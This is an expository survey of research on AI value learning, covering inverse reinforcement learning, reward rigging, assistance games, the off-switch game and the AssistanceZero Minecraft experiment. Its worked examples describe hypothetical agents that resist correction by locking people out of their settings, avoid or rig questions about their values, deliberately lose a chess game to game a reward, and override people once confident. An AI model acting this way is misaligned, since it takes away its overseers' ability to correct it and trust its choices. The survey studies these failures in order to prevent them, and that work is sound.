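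There is a step missing between the thesis and the slot. The thesis allows that for each goal a capable agent with that goal could exist. It doesn't follow that engineers can build one machine and put any goal they like into it. Christiano defined an optimizer as a box that takes in a description of a function f and finds an output x for which f(x) is high, and he allowed that building such a box might be nearly as hard as the whole problem of controlling AI. A powerful search makes many decisions along the way, about what to compute or which leads to follow, and somebody has to ensure that those serve f as well. (A later objection, from people who study neural networks, is that training leaves no place where anyone inserts a goal.)

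In 2014 Christiano thought that a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those that behave intelligently probably could not produce an approval-directed agent, because it would give designers only crude control over how the intelligence was used. He later added a note saying he now thought it probably could, and that his priority was either to handle this case or to find out exactly what prevented it.

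Skalse defends the old assumption on different grounds. A chess program that learns from the games of strong players can become about as good as they are, or slightly better by combining their strengths. To invent new strategies and play far better than humans, it needs something like a reward to maximize and a search or learning algorithm. He expects the same in other domains, so he thinks people will at some point give a system a reward function and tell it to optimize within a large, open-ended domain. If so, it's worth knowing whether the function is good, even before anyone can guarantee that the system will pursue it. He grants that his research doesn't address how to guarantee this, and that doing so may be the bigger problem.

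Researchers took some parts of the picture more seriously than others. Shah at first believed that advanced AI would have the explicit function and the open slot, but by the time he wrote *What is ambitious value learning?* in 2018, he treated them as a model that he adopted without defending. People who assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data said they did so only for convenience. It is less clear how seriously people took the finished objective. Shah assumed it for the sake of argument in that post, but in an interview the same year, Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he said that optimizing an inferred utility function off into the far future was "sort of the default assumption" when people used IRL. Christiano had a similar impression of the safety researchers he knew, but he thought practical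 machine-learning researchers mostly didn't regard learning a person's long-term values as even a distant research goal. These recollections and impressions come from only two people, so they establish that some researchers believed the picture but can't show how many.

### An objective finished before use

People wanted the objective finished because a capable agent would have a reason to protect whatever objective it had first. The household robot's learned score, for example, counts rooms and vases and ignores the cat. Suppose the robot will work for 10 days, and the family plans to correct the score after the first day. If they do, the robot tidies 4 rooms on day one and 2 on each of the other 9 days, for a total of 22. If it instead spends the time it takes to tidy 1 room on locking them out of its settings, it can follow plan C throughout and tidy 39. Locking them out is therefore the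 better choice by its current score. Hibbard built his updates into the agent's definition because of this problem. A simpler conclusion was that the first objective had to be right.

In 2019 Shah compared that requirement to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, a programmer could work out each turn of the wheel beforehand by predicting the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. Nobody expects to manage it, because small errors add up. On a straight road, a car whose heading is wrong by 1 degree is about 10 kilometres off course after 600 kilometres. With the same 1-degree error, a driver who looks up and corrects every 100 metres never strays by more than about 2 metres.

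Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, has theorems to this effect. For many motion tasks, a controller with sensors can guarantee safe arrival even against an adversary that pushes the car about, if there is a limit on how hard it can push. Without sensors, for any given plan there is typically some push that defeats it. In Shah's comparison, the wind stands for new technologies and the changes they bring in people's values, and the sensor readings stand for fresh human data. He concluded that any proposal needs some way to get the system information about what people want in radically different circumstances, but not that a person must correct an AI every few seconds. This applies even to designs that consult simulated or idealized people, who can give good feedback only if their experiences resemble what real people are going through.

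In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah considered a future in which people exist as software and can copy themselves. The principle of one vote for each person, applied literally, would then let a single voter make millions of copies and decide every election. Few people who hold that principle today would want this, but they haven't had to think about it. A utility function inferred from their present behaviour would be wrong in that future, in ways that nobody could predict from the data.

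His interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked why the AI couldn't simply keep updating the function. Shah found the idea broadly reasonable but saw two difficulties. The first is that the agent may resist correction, like the robot that locks the family out. Shah pointed out that such an agent has inconsistent preferences over time, since at every moment it treats the next correction as an obstacle. The second is that even an agent that never resists may begin long projects under today's function, and people may be unable to undo them when the function changes. He considered it settled that nobody should infer a function and then optimize it forever. The middle ground remained an open question, and one part of it, where the machine stays uncertain about what the person wants, became the assistance game.

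As Shah pointed out, the car comparison is too favorable to value learning in one respect. A driver knows where Los Angeles is, but people don't fully know what they want, so the process by which they find out needs looking after too. He was less worried that AI systems would raise questions too hard for people to answer. He thought people would probably have settled the easier parts by then, including avoiding extinction, and that AI tools could help them with the rest.

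Another way to avoid a finished objective is to learn less. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano described a range of aims. At the ambitious end, the AI learns what a person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. It may pursue quite different goals from the person's own for months or years if it judges that these better serve the person's deeper aims. At the narrow end, it learns, for example, that the person wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the person would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't start its own projects.

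Ambitious learning has to settle questions that people are unsure and inconsistent about, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and then extend the answers to creatures and technologies that don't exist yet. Christiano doubted that there is a single "what I want" behind many of these answers. Narrow learning looks feasible, and companies already need it. The objection is that people will eventually want plans no human would have thought of, and an assistant that stays close to its user's own subgoals won't produce them.

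Christiano thought that safety researchers had dismissed the narrow approach too quickly. Some of people's short-term goals are very general, such as remaining in effective control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. An AI could pursue these goals as cleverly as it could without settling the large questions, while continuing to collect data and ask people what they want. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, and their conclusions could then define longer-term goals. Or it could help with one short-term task after another, if people working with such assistants proved capable of very sophisticated plans.

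All three routes depend on the AI robustly learning a concept such as "meaningful control", which is much harder than learning about a particular appointment. An assistant may also need some idea of what a person wants from life to guess what they want this afternoon, so learning broad preferences and learning narrow ones are probably not independent. Christiano himself wrote that nobody yet understood very well how narrow learning related to the control of superintelligent systems.

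### The hand-written part moves up a level

The design still depends on the programmers' judgement when an estimate replaces U. In Dewey's agent, they write the rule for what counts as evidence about values. In Hibbard's, they write the rule for combining different people's values, which can determine which future scores highest. Shah's example of a voter with a million copies shows how a combining rule can fail when circumstances change.

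A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* made the general point through an imagined argument between two sides. The first observes that written descriptions of what we want keep failing once a system optimizes them hard, and expects descriptions built from data to fail in the same way. The second answers that values are too complex to write out, but that an instruction to consult all the data about people is short and so avoids the complexity. The first denies that the instruction is short. Someone has to specify which part of the world is "the human" and decide what to do when people contradict themselves. Many goals are consistent with the same actions, and looking inside the brain doesn't help unless there is already a way to interpret what is there. A learner couldn't pick up the answers to these problems from the world, so people have to specify them, and can get them wrong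 just as they got the values wrong.

Shah agreed with nearly all of this and said that the next posts in his series would make the same points.

In the same discussion, another commenter tried to get round the problem by having the AI learn in two steps. It would first learn only how a person wants to live while working out their values, which might mean somewhere safe, with other people to talk to and help with the philosophy. It would then learn the full utility function from lives lived that way. Shah replied that this proposal also has a model of human error, in which anything a person does might be a mistake except what they say about how they want their life to go. He thought this model was better than most. The commenter answered that he was almost certainly also mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

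Christiano's 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* had explained why value learning depends so heavily on the error model. To set aside every practical obstacle, it assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find some reasonable representation of some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

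The table leaves nothing to predict, so a system that follows it copies the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system must decide which parts of the behaviour to keep, and its only basis for deciding is the error model. In Christiano's words, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Predictive accuracy, the usual test in machine learning, can't identify the right error model, because error models that imply completely different values can predict the same behaviour.

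He didn't think this mattered much in narrow domains. Someone driving from one place to another behaves more or less rationally, and a simple error model is about right. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. He also doubted that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

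### Cake, salad and three planners

Christiano's argument left open whether a clever enough learner might find the right error model by itself. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that it can't from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner holds all of the person's skill and all of their biases. A pair fits the person if p(R) is what the person actually does. (People thus get the same two parts that the old design gave to the AI, an objective and something that acts on it.)

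Take someone who always picks cake over salad. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Predicted choice | What a helper maximizing the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

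The three explanations predict the same choice at every meal of this kind, so watching for longer doesn't separate them. Adding more dishes doesn't help either, because on any menu the rational planner fits the person's choice with a reward of 1 for the dish picked and 0 for the rest, and the anti-rational planner fits it with the signs reversed.

The indifferent planner returns cake for every reward function, so its row could contain any numbers and the prediction would stay the same. Every possible reward function therefore fits the behaviour when combined with some planner. The learner cannot infer anything about the reward from the behaviour without an assumption about the planner.

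Hedging can at best halve a cautious helper's worst-case loss. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the helper always serves cake, the person might value cake at −1 and salad at 1. The regret, which is the loss compared with the best choice, would then be 2, the worst possible. Always serving salad carries the same risk. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected reward is 0 whichever food the person prefers, and the regret is 1. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible.

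Results of this kind usually go away once the learner prefers simple explanations. Nothing in past observations rules out that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, but the hypothesis that it will rise is simpler. The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. Measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument then has four steps:

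1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Each row of the table can be built from the behaviour with a short addition. For the first row it is "give 1 to whatever the person picks, then take the highest". The second row adds two minus signs. The third ignores the reward.
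3. All three rows are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.
4. Whatever the true pair is, reversing both the planner and the reward gives another that fits and is almost exactly as short, since the two reversals cancel. In this second pair the person wants the opposite of everything they truly want.

Suppose the person would, on reflection, put health above taste, but gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. Describing this requires a value for taste, a value for health, an account of what cake does to the body, and a rule for impatience. Every row of the table gives a shorter explanation, so a learner that prefers short explanations will choose one of them over the true one.

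The last part of the argument, that the true pair is longer than the three in the table, is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by pointing to how much detail a real account of human bias needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An adequate planner has to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another study people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. So even someone with complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would have many choices to make in describing it.

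The simplicity result also depends on the programming language. One could devise a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and all its rivals are enormously long, but only by already knowing which pair is true.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly. Like Shah's unlimited data, this is a simplifying assumption, but here it supports the conclusion, because a learner that can't find the reward with perfect data won't find it with poorer data of the same sort.

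### Assumptions that rule out the wrong planners

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hoped that a few such assumptions would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

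People infer someone's goals, Shah suggested to the Future of Life Institute, by asking what they themselves would want if they were behaving that way. This works because human minds are alike. It works less well across cultures, and he had noticed Americans struggling to grasp how Indians see family expectations. He also proposed an assumption that a machine might use, that people choose nearly optimally when the consequences are obvious. This rules out the anti-rational planner, who would have to get every easy choice wrong. But if the learner decides that the consequences of eating cake are obvious, it also rules out the impatient planner, even though that might be the true one.

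Most work on IRL uses the milder assumption that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. They are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. If someone picks cake over salad on 9 days out of 10, the learner infers that cake is worth more by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. If they pick it on 99 days out of 100, the difference is ln 99, or about 4.6 units. This inference is sensible when mistakes are random, but when someone makes the same mistake every day, the learner interprets it as a strong preference.

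Daniel Filan objected to the cake example on AXRP. He said a system that watched someone's whole life would also see them fasten their seatbelt, so it would be unlikely to conclude that they don't care about staying alive. Shah answered that a learner that assumes perfect rationality would instead conclude that the person objects to violent accidents but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes. Such a learner can explain any mistake as a preference by adding distinctions like this one.

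In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and three co-authors tested whether a system could learn people's biases rather than having to assume them. They simulated people moving about small grid worlds with five kinds of bias: two forms of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, overconfidence, underconfidence and a failure to plan far ahead. The system used a neural network to represent how these people planned, and learned the network and the rewards together from the simulated behaviour. The researchers then worked out the best possible behaviour for the learned rewards and measured how much true reward it earned.

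Without further assumptions it earned about zero on average, as a random reward function would be expected to in those worlds, so the impossibility result applied in practice. They tried two remedies. In one, they first trained the network to plan optimally, so that it would start close to rational and change only as far as the behaviour required. In the other, they gave it the true rewards for half of the tasks, so that it could learn the biases before inferring the remaining rewards.

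Both remedies did slightly better than assuming that people are optimal or noisily rational. Shah had expected the true rewards to help much more than the head start, but on average they helped only slightly more. The remedies beat the two assumptions only when those assumptions were also tested with a neural-network planner, which added errors of its own. Someone who assumed noisy rationality could avoid those errors by using an exact planner. In 2018 Shah described the results as somewhere in the middle, "maybe more on the negative side".

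### When the error model is slightly wrong

No error model will be perfectly accurate, so *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks how much accuracy is enough. Skalse thinks IRL may be workable if a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward, but if it can lead to a large one, he says, "we should probably give up on IRL". He has written several papers on the question, partly because IRL can learn from anything people do, which gives it far more data than methods that need people to label examples.

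Part of the work is to define a small error in a reward function, since rewards that are numerically close can still lead to different choices. Suppose the true rewards are 0.501 for cake and 0.499 for salad. A learner that swaps them gets each number wrong by only 0.002 but ranks the dishes in the opposite order. If it had inferred 501 and 499, each number would be off by about 500, yet every choice would be right. Skalse and his co-authors therefore developed distance measures based on how two rewards rank policies.

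Another paper on his list, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The household robot's score had this weakness, since it fitted the family's behaviour but failed on plan C.

Skalse asks what happens when a learner makes the wrong assumption about how people discount delayed rewards. The standard assumption is that people discount at a constant rate, so each day's delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, say 0.99. Hyperbolic discounters give very little weight to tomorrow compared with today, but hardly distinguish day 30 from day 31. In Shah's example, someone prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but takes the one chocolate when day 30 arrives.

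If the learner sees only the choice on day 30, it infers that one chocolate now is worth more than 0.99 times the value of two, so a second chocolate adds at most about 1% to the value of the first. A helper that believed this would make little effort to get the person a second chocolate, even if they would enjoy it as much as the first. If the learner also sees the earlier choice, it has to conclude that 0.99 times the value of two chocolates is both more and less than the value of one. No other constant rate removes the contradiction. The learner must either treat one of the choices as noise or conclude that the person's taste in chocolate changes on day 30.

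## Agents that learn their objective while acting, 2015 to 2026

A learner that only watches someone eat chocolate can't tell whether the person is impatient or just likes chocolate. A learner that can also act could ask, or offer something else and see what happens. Dewey's agent would have learned this way, but an agent's actions also affect what it learns, which was the main argument for separating learning from maximizing. The household robot, for instance, gained by locking the family out of its settings. Asking questions creates a less obvious problem, even for an agent that fully accepts the answers.

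### Questions an agent avoids

An agent that can predict how people will answer its questions can let its present values influence which values it acquires. Armstrong called this problem motivated value selection in 2015. The agent might ask someone who is tired, word the question ambiguously, or choose hypothetical cases that draw out a reply that suits its present values. In extreme cases, it could bribe the person or take over the channel and send itself the answer.

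His example comes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two values, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts deaths caused. It can bake 1 cake or cause 3 deaths. Before choosing, it can ask which value is right, and it will accept whatever answer it gets.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and scores 1, and half the time it hears "death" and scores 3, for an average of 2, so it should ask. But a small error in the formula can make the agent judge its later actions by its present, undecided values. The cake then scores 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking averages only 1 and the agent doesn't ask.

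Judging later actions by later values removes this fault but leaves another. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". Asking would lead to 1 cake and a score of 1, while not asking would still give 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it. The agent therefore doesn't ask. If its options were instead to bake 3 cakes or cause 1 death, it would give up some of its score to hear the answer it had already predicted.

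A forecaster who is certain that tomorrow she will put the chance of rain at 90% should put it at 90% today. Armstrong wanted the same to hold for values, and called the rule conservation of expected ethics:

> the expected future value of P(u is right), given action a, equals P(u is right) now, for every a

The agent can still learn a lot under this rule. An answer may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand. An agent that already expects to hear "cake" must value cake now, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

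Armstrong then found a gap in the rule. Suppose an agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right value. It can make 3 of whichever is easier or 1 of the other, and it doesn't yet know which is easier but will find out before it chooses. Without further information, it makes 3 of the easier one and has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder one is right, it makes 1 of that and scores 1. The agent does better by avoiding this message, even though the rule holds because cake and death are equally likely to be right before and after it. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold conditional on every fact, such as "cakes are easy". He said it wasn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the stronger rule might be too strong to be useful.

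Armstrong's second design compensates the agent for each change to its values, without using probabilities over values. The household robot expected to tidy 39 rooms if it locked the family out and 22 if it let them correct its score. Under Armstrong's scheme, the robot receives a credit for the correction equal to what it would have expected under the old score minus what it expects under the new one. Without locks or corrections it would have tidied 40 rooms, so accepting the correction is now worth 40 and locking the family out is still worth 39.

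Until the correction, the robot acts as if none were coming, so it will give up anything that counts only under the new score in exchange for a tiny gain under the old one. It also has no reason to keep the correction mechanism working.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximizing it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues note that these are usually separate stages. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given a complete history of actions and observations. The agent picks the policy it expects to score highest by the reward function it will have learned at the end.

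A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the candidates. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can then reveal those facts but can't change which reward function is right.

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 10 if its objective is A and 2 if it is B, and it finds out which by asking one of two teachers. The first always answers A and the second always answers B. The agent asks the first and earns 10, so it has chosen its objective rather than learned it. If asking the first teacher lowers the reward by 1, the agent still asks it, because 9 is more than the 2 it would earn by asking the second. But this choice is worse by both objectives, since it gives 9 instead of 10 measured by A, and 1 instead of 2 measured by B.

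Now suppose both teachers read their answer from the same note, which is equally likely to contain A or B. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 whichever teacher it asks. It no longer has a reason to prefer either teacher, so if the first charges 1, it asks the second.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's plans don't affect its expectation about a fact it can't change. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The agent's best behaviour is therefore the same under both.

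A process can be unriggable but still influenceable, as when two teachers each toss a separate coin to decide whether to say A or B. The agent can't make A more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the coins differ, the agent's choice of teacher determines the answer, so the process is influenceable. The theorem replaces this process with one in which the right objective depends on both coins. If both teachers would say A, the objective is 1.5A − 0.5B. If they would disagree, it is 0.5A + 0.5B. Once one teacher has said A, these two cases are equally likely, and their average is A.

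An equivalent of this kind doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward. Either way it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

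Armstrong and colleagues also tested these ideas on a simulated child choosing a career. The child moves on a small grid. One step north of its starting point is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Its father is one step west and its mother two steps east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward, and the first parent it reaches determines which career is right. If it asks neither, it stays evenly divided between the two careers.

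They compared this child with one that pursues whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. They scored both children by the mother's answer, which they took as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary child learns to do | Its score | The other child's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother and back, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
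| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, equally likely on either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary child credits itself with 4.9, half the value of the money minus one move. It could predict the answer "doctor" but avoids hearing it, like Armstrong's agent with the cake.

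The second child uses a general remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change what was written. If it is told to maximize the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximize the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering is again pointless, because a forged note contains no information about what that person would have written.

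The remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". So, as with Dewey's agent, designers have to finish the rule that turns evidence into an objective before the agent starts.

### A reward that only the person knows

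Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a model in which the reward stays fixed while the machine learns about it. They saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a person's reward function and then having a robot act on it. The first is that the robot may adopt her reward as its own, so that after watching her make coffee each morning, it wants coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of increasing her reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that IRL assumes she goes about her business while the robot watches, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. She could teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare beans are, and the robot could learn more by asking what the steam button does.

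The model is a game between a person and a robot, of a kind now called an assistance game. A number or list of numbers, θ, determines the reward function. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the prior probability of each value. At each step, both observe the state of the world, choose their actions, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim separately. In terminology from 2020, learning about θ is uninfluenceable, because θ is set before the game starts and the robot can't change it.

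Games in which players have private information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this one is easier because θ is the only private information. It reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Even the reduced problem can be very hard. The reduction also assumes that both players follow an agreed plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible with real people.

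Apprenticeship is a special case in which a robot first learns from demonstrations and is then deployed to work alone. It gets no more evidence during deployment, so it does best by acting as if θ were equal to the average of its remaining estimates. The two-stage picture therefore describes the right behaviour for a robot that can no longer learn from people.

Even so, a person who does what is best for herself at the moment is not the best teacher. In their example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so in an expert demonstration she would make 2 staples. A robot that expects such demonstrations infers that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 more staples. She ends up with 92 staples worth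 0.51 each, or 46.92 in total.

If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making one of each gives the higher total when 51 exceeds 92 × (1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, θ must also be below 51/92. An expert demonstrator would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

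Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrators steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. Demonstrations chosen to teach the robot also visited other good areas, and the robot then did significantly better on its own. The robot learned most when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly competent but not perfect. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfection, too many reward functions fitted the same path.

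The experiment shows that a robot can misread people who are trying to help it, though it doesn't show how well people teach, because the demonstrator was a program. A learner that assumes expert demonstrations would treat the single paperclip as a preference, when the person made it only to teach the robot. The human error model needs to cover teaching as well as mistakes.

### The off switch

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose the household robot is considering an action it thinks is worth +10 to the family with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The family knows which value is right and can switch the robot off before it acts.

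| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without giving them the chance to stop it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Drops the idea | 0 |
| Lets the family decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Leaving the switch alone is worth 4 more than acting regardless. Nobody had to program the robot to obey, because the family's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good. If the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p, so deferring is worth 10 × (1 − p) more. This difference is 4 when p is 0.6, 0.1 when p is 0.99, and zero when the robot is certain.

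People also make mistakes. If the family decides wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 10p − 10q. The robot then gains by deferring only if q is less than 1 − p, that is, if the family is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be in assuming the action is good. The point at which it stops deferring therefore depends on its estimate of the family's error rate. If it estimates 5%, it will override them once it is more than 95% sure the action is good.

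Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people about what they want, it learns nothing new from their attempts to stop it. It may still be uncertain, but deferring won't reduce the uncertainty, so it maximizes the average of its remaining estimates, as in the deployment phase.

An assistance game gives people control for as long as the robot has something relevant left to learn from them, and the designers' list of possible reward functions affects how long that is. Losing that control would do no harm if the robot's final estimate were right, but the robot can become certain of a false reward function if the designers leave the true one off the list. For example, if every candidate ignores a family's cat, the family's protests can only shift probability among candidates that ignore it. The robot may end up sure of one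 of them and treat further protests as mistakes.

### Learning and acting together

Even if both designs can end in the same place, their behavior along the way matters. Rohin Shah and several co-authors compared assistance with ordinary reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the 2020 paper concluded that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward-learning algorithms can. The household robot shows one way this could happen. A robot that learns while working can start with the rooms where tidying raises every candidate score and ask about the cat only when it is about to close the door, whereas a robot with a separate learning stage has to ask in advance about everything that might matter later.

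Shah's comparison, like the original model, assumes the person fully knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Lawrence Chan et al., 2019) dropped that assumption. The person repeatedly suggests one of several actions, each with a fixed average reward that she doesn't know. The robot takes that action or a different one, and she sees how good the result was.

The paper's main result is that a robot can do lasting harm by treating someone who is still learning what she wants as if she already knew. Suppose someone has eaten only porridge for breakfast and asks for it again. If the robot takes this as a settled preference and always serves porridge, she never finds out that she would like eggs better. More observation won't help, because the robot's own behaviour keeps her requests the same. The paper also describes a robot that avoids this problem when the person most often requests whatever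 has gone best so far. It usually serves what she requests most but occasionally tries other options, less and less often without ever stopping. In the long run the pair settle on the best option.

In 2026, Chan still thought the paper's central idea was good but didn't think it had been very useful, because it is hard to model explicitly how people learn what they like. The paper had avoided that difficulty by using simple invented people and leaving the rest to general-purpose optimization. Chan thought the wider approach had never gained traction.

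### An assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *AssistanceZero*. They called assistance games "poorly studied" and said researchers had largely dismissed them for complex settings because planning under uncertainty about rewards seemed intractable and because the assistant needs a model of how people respond to it. Earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

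Laidlaw and colleagues designed a game in which a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan. The site is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (counting air), and there are about 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose 1 point for each mistake. The assistant can do some things with little information, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, but it needs to know more about the plan to add decorations.

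Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a simulated person as the partner. The basic version built nothing useful. Early in training, the assistant placed most of its blocks wrongly and lost points for them, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best variant built 7% of the house, partly because it rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

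Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The assistant's network also predicts the hidden plan and the person's next action, so the search can estimate what each move would achieve. Over 1,000 test games with the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. The pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone, and the person placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200.

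PPO had to learn what to build and how to act from the same noisy score, and AssistanceZero improved on it by separating the two. Like the older learn-then-maximize design, AssistanceZero has a separate estimate of the objective and a planner that maximizes it, but the estimate changes with every block the person places. In one test, the assistant built a wall too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Some of the objective is still fixed in advance, since the goal is always an arrangement of blocks and the score is the number of changes still needed to reach it.

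Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people as training partners. The two that chose near-optimal actions built much faster than real players, predicted their actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted them well but built too slowly, finishing at most 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while real players finished 95%. The best partners combined imitation with some planning. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these, which finished 91%, for the main comparison. Their recordings came from only 18 games with five people, so a usable human model didn't need much data in this narrow task.

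They then compared the assistant with two others, which they trained using methods similar to those common for language models. One learned to predict what a player would do next and acted when it was confident, much as a coding tool completes a line. The other started from the same network and learned to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
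|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also played. Each built the same house five times. The first round was for practice, and in the other four they built alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

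The results show that the method can work with far more goals than anyone had tried before, but not that it is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a policy on rewards derived from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out because judges would have had to compare single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The imitating assistant was also at a disadvantage, since only half of the 18 recorded games included an expert helper to imitate.

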